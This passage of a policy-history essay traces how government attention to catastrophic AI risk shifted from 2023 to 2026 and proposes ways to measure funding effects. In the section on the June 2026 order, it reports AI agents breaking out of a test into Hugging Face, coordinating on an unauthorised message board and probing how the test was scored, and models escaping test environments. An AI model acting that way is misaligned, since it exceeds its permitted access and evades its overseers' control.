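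Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits as a guide to which harms researchers should study. That would help with harms that reach court, but it would also direct research towards harms to people who can afford to sue. Companies have a reason to fix errors that customers complain about, but less reason to look for mistakes that customers never notice, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose. A public agency or a foundation would probably have to pay for research on those mistakes.

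## What turned government attention between 2023 and 2026

Copyright remained in dispute throughout the years after ChatGPT's release, but governments' interest in catastrophic risk rose in 2023 and fell in 2025, when they turned towards economic growth and national security. In 2026 the American government began to worry again about what the most advanced models could do.

Each shift in government attention could have come from events such as a new model or an accident, from experts who persuaded officials, from money that paid for the persuasion, or from a change of government. The order of dates can rule out causes that came after a shift, but it can't prove which of the remaining ones mattered.

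| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | The crypto exchange FTX, a large funder of AI safety, collapses; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March to May 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; experts publish the pause letter and the extinction statement |
| September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley summit; Britain and the US announce safety institutes |
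| July 2024 | Labour wins the British election |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump returns to office; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| February 2025 | France hosts the Paris summit; Britain renames its institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its institute |
| March 2026 | The White House publishes an AI policy framework |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on AI security |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
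| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax |

### Extinction in official documents before ChatGPT

Kayser-Bril, who thinks warnings of catastrophe are a diversion, uses older documents to argue that officials didn't worry about the collapse of society until the industry brought it up. This is right about Europe. The European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, discusses opaque algorithms, unfair decisions about jobs and benefits, facial recognition and discrimination, but its account of AI's risks doesn't mention extinction.

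The claim is wrong about the United States, at least if Kayser-Bril meant the best-known American report of 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report describes a scenario in which computers control critical systems and humans are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". But the council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

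The council reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. Dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety would be the best preparation for more extreme ones, along with some research on the longer term. This is close to the opposite of the distraction hypothesis, since work on near-term harms would also reduce catastrophic risk. But the advice depended on having plenty of time, and the council agreed with private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person across all mental tasks was at least decades away.

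Experts had already raised the risk of AI catastrophe with the White House, which asked for information in the summer of 2016 and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, covers the submissions on safety and quotes the White House report's passage on extinction. Elon Musk had also given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute by then. Advocacy and funding therefore existed more than six years before the extinction statement, but they weren't enough to put catastrophe on the policy agenda. By 2023 the technology was far more impressive, and many experts no longer thought they had decades to prepare.

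### The turn towards catastrophe in 2023

In her main speech of the year, European Commission president von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). A San Francisco nonprofit had published the one-sentence statement less than four months earlier, in May. Her use of it is unusually direct evidence of experts' influence.

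The speech fits the diversion theory less well. Kayser-Bril says the warning and von der Leyen's praise for American companies' voluntary rules were a few seconds apart, but about 350 words separate them. In between, von der Leyen asked the parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed a joint statement, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

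They also listed bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content, and called them all "critically important", but left these near-term harms mainly to existing international bodies. They didn't mention copyright. The work they planned to do together, on shared evidence, safety testing and a research network, focused on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk. Britain and the US also announced AI safety institutes that week to test advanced models.

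The timing of this turn fits the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came before both the letters and the official response. A change of government can't explain it, because Joe Biden, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen had all taken office before ChatGPT came out.

Experts seem to have influenced how governments acted on their new interest in AI. When Britain announced its £100 million taskforce in April 2023, before the extinction statement, it presented the taskforce largely as a way to build and adopt AI in Britain. By the autumn the taskforce was concentrating on the dangers of advanced models, and it then became the safety institute. Price noted that existential risk had by then come up in both the White House and 10 Downing Street. ChatGPT alone might have led ministers to spend money on AI, but without the letters they would have had less reason to spend it on the dangers of advanced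 models.

### The turn towards growth and security in 2025

The next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, had "Action" in its title instead of "Safety". JD Vance, the new American vice-president, used his speech there to dismiss the emphasis on safety. A year later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said Vance had sought to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

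The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, describes how the administration later published a plan for American dominance in AI and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

Both countries then renamed their safety institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit ended. The government said the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to focus on demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

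The word "safety" disappeared from both names, but much of the work on severe risk continued as national security. The plan the White House published in July 2025 was similarly mixed, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. The plan calls for removing regulations and reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's actions, but it also supports model evaluations, research on how models work, biosecurity measures and safeguards against deepfakes. Bias lost more government attention than bioweapons did, which counts against the view that near-term harms benefit whenever officials talk less about extinction.

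Trump's return explains the American change well. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day. A change of leadership explains less in Britain, where Labour had been in power for seven months and had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It cannot explain the European Commission's change, because von der Leyen was still president. In the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

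Economic competition could explain why all three moved in the same direction. DeepSeek's R1 model, released three weeks before the summit, persuaded many people that China was close behind the US. European worries about growth were older. Von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement and asked the economist Mario Draghi for a report on competitiveness in the same 2023 speech. American pressure may also have mattered, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other causes because everything happened within a few weeks.

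Experts continued to warn about AI's risks. In January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley to inform these meetings. It was probably the most authoritative statement of those risks up to that point, but governments turned their attention away from them two weeks later.

Philanthropic funding explains the change in government attention even less well. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and related work more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the subject became less of a priority in Washington, London and Brussels. Industry donors had more opportunity to influence the American shift, since some technology investors backed Trump's campaign. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, too late to have caused that shift.

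### The American order of June 2026

At the start of 2026 the White House still treated worry about AI as a problem in itself. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reported David Sacks's warning in January that pessimism could cost the US its lead. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, lists the seven priorities of the policy framework that followed in March: child protection, safeguards for communities near AI infrastructure, copyright, free speech, innovation, training for workers, and a national law to override state laws.

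None of the seven priorities was about catastrophe, and at least three were about near-term harms. This partly fits the distraction hypothesis, because officials included copyright and children when they weren't discussing extinction. But listing a harm takes little commitment. The last priority would have removed state protections, and Smith finds that the framework generally favours clearing obstacles to AI development.

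Then Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find security flaws people had missed for decades. The Hill reported that this shook the administration's hands-off approach and led to discussions about checking new models before release. Officials contradicted each other for days, and a former Trump White House staffer complained of "flip-flopping".

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security, and a national security memorandum followed four days later. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two documents, though both are also meant to speed up AI adoption.

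The system soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes this arrangement as licensing in practice, though the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement.

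The order came before the incident people most often associate with the new concern. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

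Neither this break-in nor Coxon's resignation can have caused an order signed in June. Trump was president before and after the change, so an election can't explain it. AI industry super PACs had spent heavily on candidates who favoured light regulation, which should have pushed the government the other way. The largest wave of safety grants that year, Coefficient's $352 million in August, came after the order.

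Officials depended heavily on Anthropic to learn what Mythos could do, so the new model wasn't an event in quite the same way as an earthquake. Anthropic has long argued that advanced models need more oversight, which made its warning both news of an event and advocacy by a commercially funded expert. This warning differed from earlier ones because outsiders could check the flaws the model found.

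Attention from the White House didn't guarantee a stable agency to do the work. Chris Fall, who led the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July after three months in the job and gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation and the attacks on "doomerism"

The July incidents did affect what came next. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that these announcements had raised fears of AI systems going rogue before Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety that week.

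Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed them the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By 12 September, three senators who disagreed about AI had united behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Members of Congress had already introduced bipartisan AI bills in 2023, so the article goes too far in crediting the resignation with achieving what a decade of hearings and vetoed bills had not.

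Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and Jan Leike in 2024, but neither man's warning prompted this kind of response in Congress. The most likely difference is that Coxon spoke just after two companies had admitted losing control of their models, so readers could connect his warning with those events. Anthropic and OpenAI were also large and preparing to go public, which would have made the story bigger.

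Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The speed of the reaction is weak evidence for that, because Sanders already wanted strict rules and could respond within a day without advance notice. Messages sent before the posts between Coxon and a company or campaign group would be much better evidence.

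Trump responded by denying the danger. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fear of AI with warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Yet in October Lawfare was still analysing his government's system for checking models before release. The president's statements alone would therefore suggest that the US had turned further away from severe risk, although official actions alone would suggest the opposite.

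Other officials attacked effective altruism, and the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini and Nolan argue that the campaign was meant to discredit worries about AI before they led to laws, because the administration feared losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. They also say the campaign may have given the movement its biggest platform yet. That's plausible in agenda-setting terms, since telling millions of people that AI won't destroy the world also prompts them to consider whether it will.

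Politicians outside Washington kept moving towards stricter control. By 28 September several heads of state had issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute responded by asking for immediate limits on AI that improves itself. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in this case the incident clearly prompted the government's action.

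### What Americans told pollsters

The administration's denials don't seem to have reassured many people. The main American polls from the autumn of 2026 asked quite different questions:

| Poll | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
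| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too slowly | 8% |

The first figure is from Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), the second from Forlini and Nolan, and the last two from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

The ten-point gap between Quinnipiac and Politico may reflect differences in their questions rather than in the kinds of people they reached. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire, whereas calling it a moderate risk is more of a judgement about probability. AP-NORC's question doesn't mention any particular harm, so its 64% includes people who fear for their jobs, their children or their electricity bills as well as people who fear extinction.

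Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, so one badly worded question is unlikely to have produced the result. But agreement among surveys about general feelings is weak evidence of salience in the sense McCombs and Shaw measured in Chapel Hill, where voters could name only a few concerns. None of these three questions made people choose between AI and, say, the cost of housing, or between extinction and faulty medical advice.

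Forlini and Nolan write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration started its campaign. A single Politico poll can't show that, and any increase could also be due to Coxon's resignation and the company leaders' warnings, which came in the same weeks. The worry may also be older. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, before the extinction statement, found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The two polls asked different questions, but if concern was roughly stable, public opinion can't explain why the government turned away from the subject in 2025 and partly back in 2026.

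### Whether grants come before attention

The dates give little support to the idea that funding alone caused any of the three turns. Coefficient's spending rose in 2025 as official attention fell, which counts against an immediate effect. Funding could still have had a slower effect, by paying for years of research and training that became useful once an event got officials interested. That is harder to test, because almost any grant can look like a cause if the assumed delay is long enough. With a delay of one year, for example, Coefficient's 2025 grants line up with the American turn of 2026.

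A fair test would set the delay between grants and attention before looking at the data, and would also check whether attention predicts grants. It probably does, because foundation staff also read the news and listen to experts.

The sudden loss of FTX's funding is more informative, because news about AI did not cause the exchange's bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and some colleagues had set up the Future Fund in early 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund had committed roughly $160 million by September. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff, who had resigned the day before, warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

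Interest in catastrophic risk grew faster in 2023 than ever before, despite the loss of FTX's funding. If current funding drove attention, that loss should have slowed it. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, and FTX's new managers later went to court for information about those payments. The center still organised the extinction statement, which was widely quoted in 2023.

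ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and its effect was large enough that it could have hidden a substantial loss of influence among the groups FTX had funded. Other donors also replaced some of the money, and the people whose training FTX had paid for kept their expertise. A one-sentence statement costs little to produce, so funding may matter more for fellowships and long reports. Researchers could better measure the effect of the lost funding by comparing organisations that lost FTX grants with similar ones that relied on other donors, and counting how often journalists and legislators cited each group over the next two years.

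### Comparing countries with different funding

Researchers could also compare countries using difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect of funding by subtracting the change in a country that didn't receive it from the change in a country that did. The invented numbers below show how often members of two parliaments mention catastrophic AI risk in a year, before and after donors start funding experts in the first country.

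| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with new funding | 20 | 65 | +45 |
| Similar country without it | 15 | 45 | +30 |

The estimated effect is (65 − 20) − (45 − 15) = 15 mentions. A campaigner who looked only at the first country might attribute all 45 additional mentions to the donors, but 30 of them would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because a new model drew attention in both countries.

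The calculation assumes that without the funding, mentions would have risen by the same number in both countries. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the two countries in earlier years. If mentions were rising faster in the first country before any grants arrived, donors may have chosen it because its politicians were interested.

Even if the two countries have similar histories, the estimated effect can depend on whether the comparison uses numbers or proportions. Mentions in the second country tripled. If mentions in the first country would also have tripled without the funding, they would have reached 60, and the effect of the funding would be 5 mentions instead of 15.

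Influence that crosses borders is a bigger problem for AI. Suppose that ten of the second country's 45 mentions were reactions to speeches in the first. Without them, its increase would have been 20, and the true effect of the funding would be 25. Something similar happened after Bletchley, when Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own AI safety institutes, although foundations such as Coefficient had spent far less there than in Britain or the US. Their decisions show that a government can take up catastrophic risk without much local philanthropy, but philanthropy may still have mattered, because those governments were partly copying two countries that had a lot of it.

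The best comparisons would probably be between European countries with the same EU laws and the same news about new models but different numbers of grant-funded experts. Most parliaments publish their debates, and many foundations publish their grants, so much of the data already exists.

Researchers could use the same records to test the distraction hypothesis in a way that experiments on readers can't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mentions of copyright rose from 30 to 40 in the country with new funding and from 30 to 50 in the other. The estimate would be (40 − 30) − (50 − 30) = −10. Mentions of copyright would have risen in both parliaments, but by ten fewer than expected in the one where donors had paid experts to talk about catastrophe.
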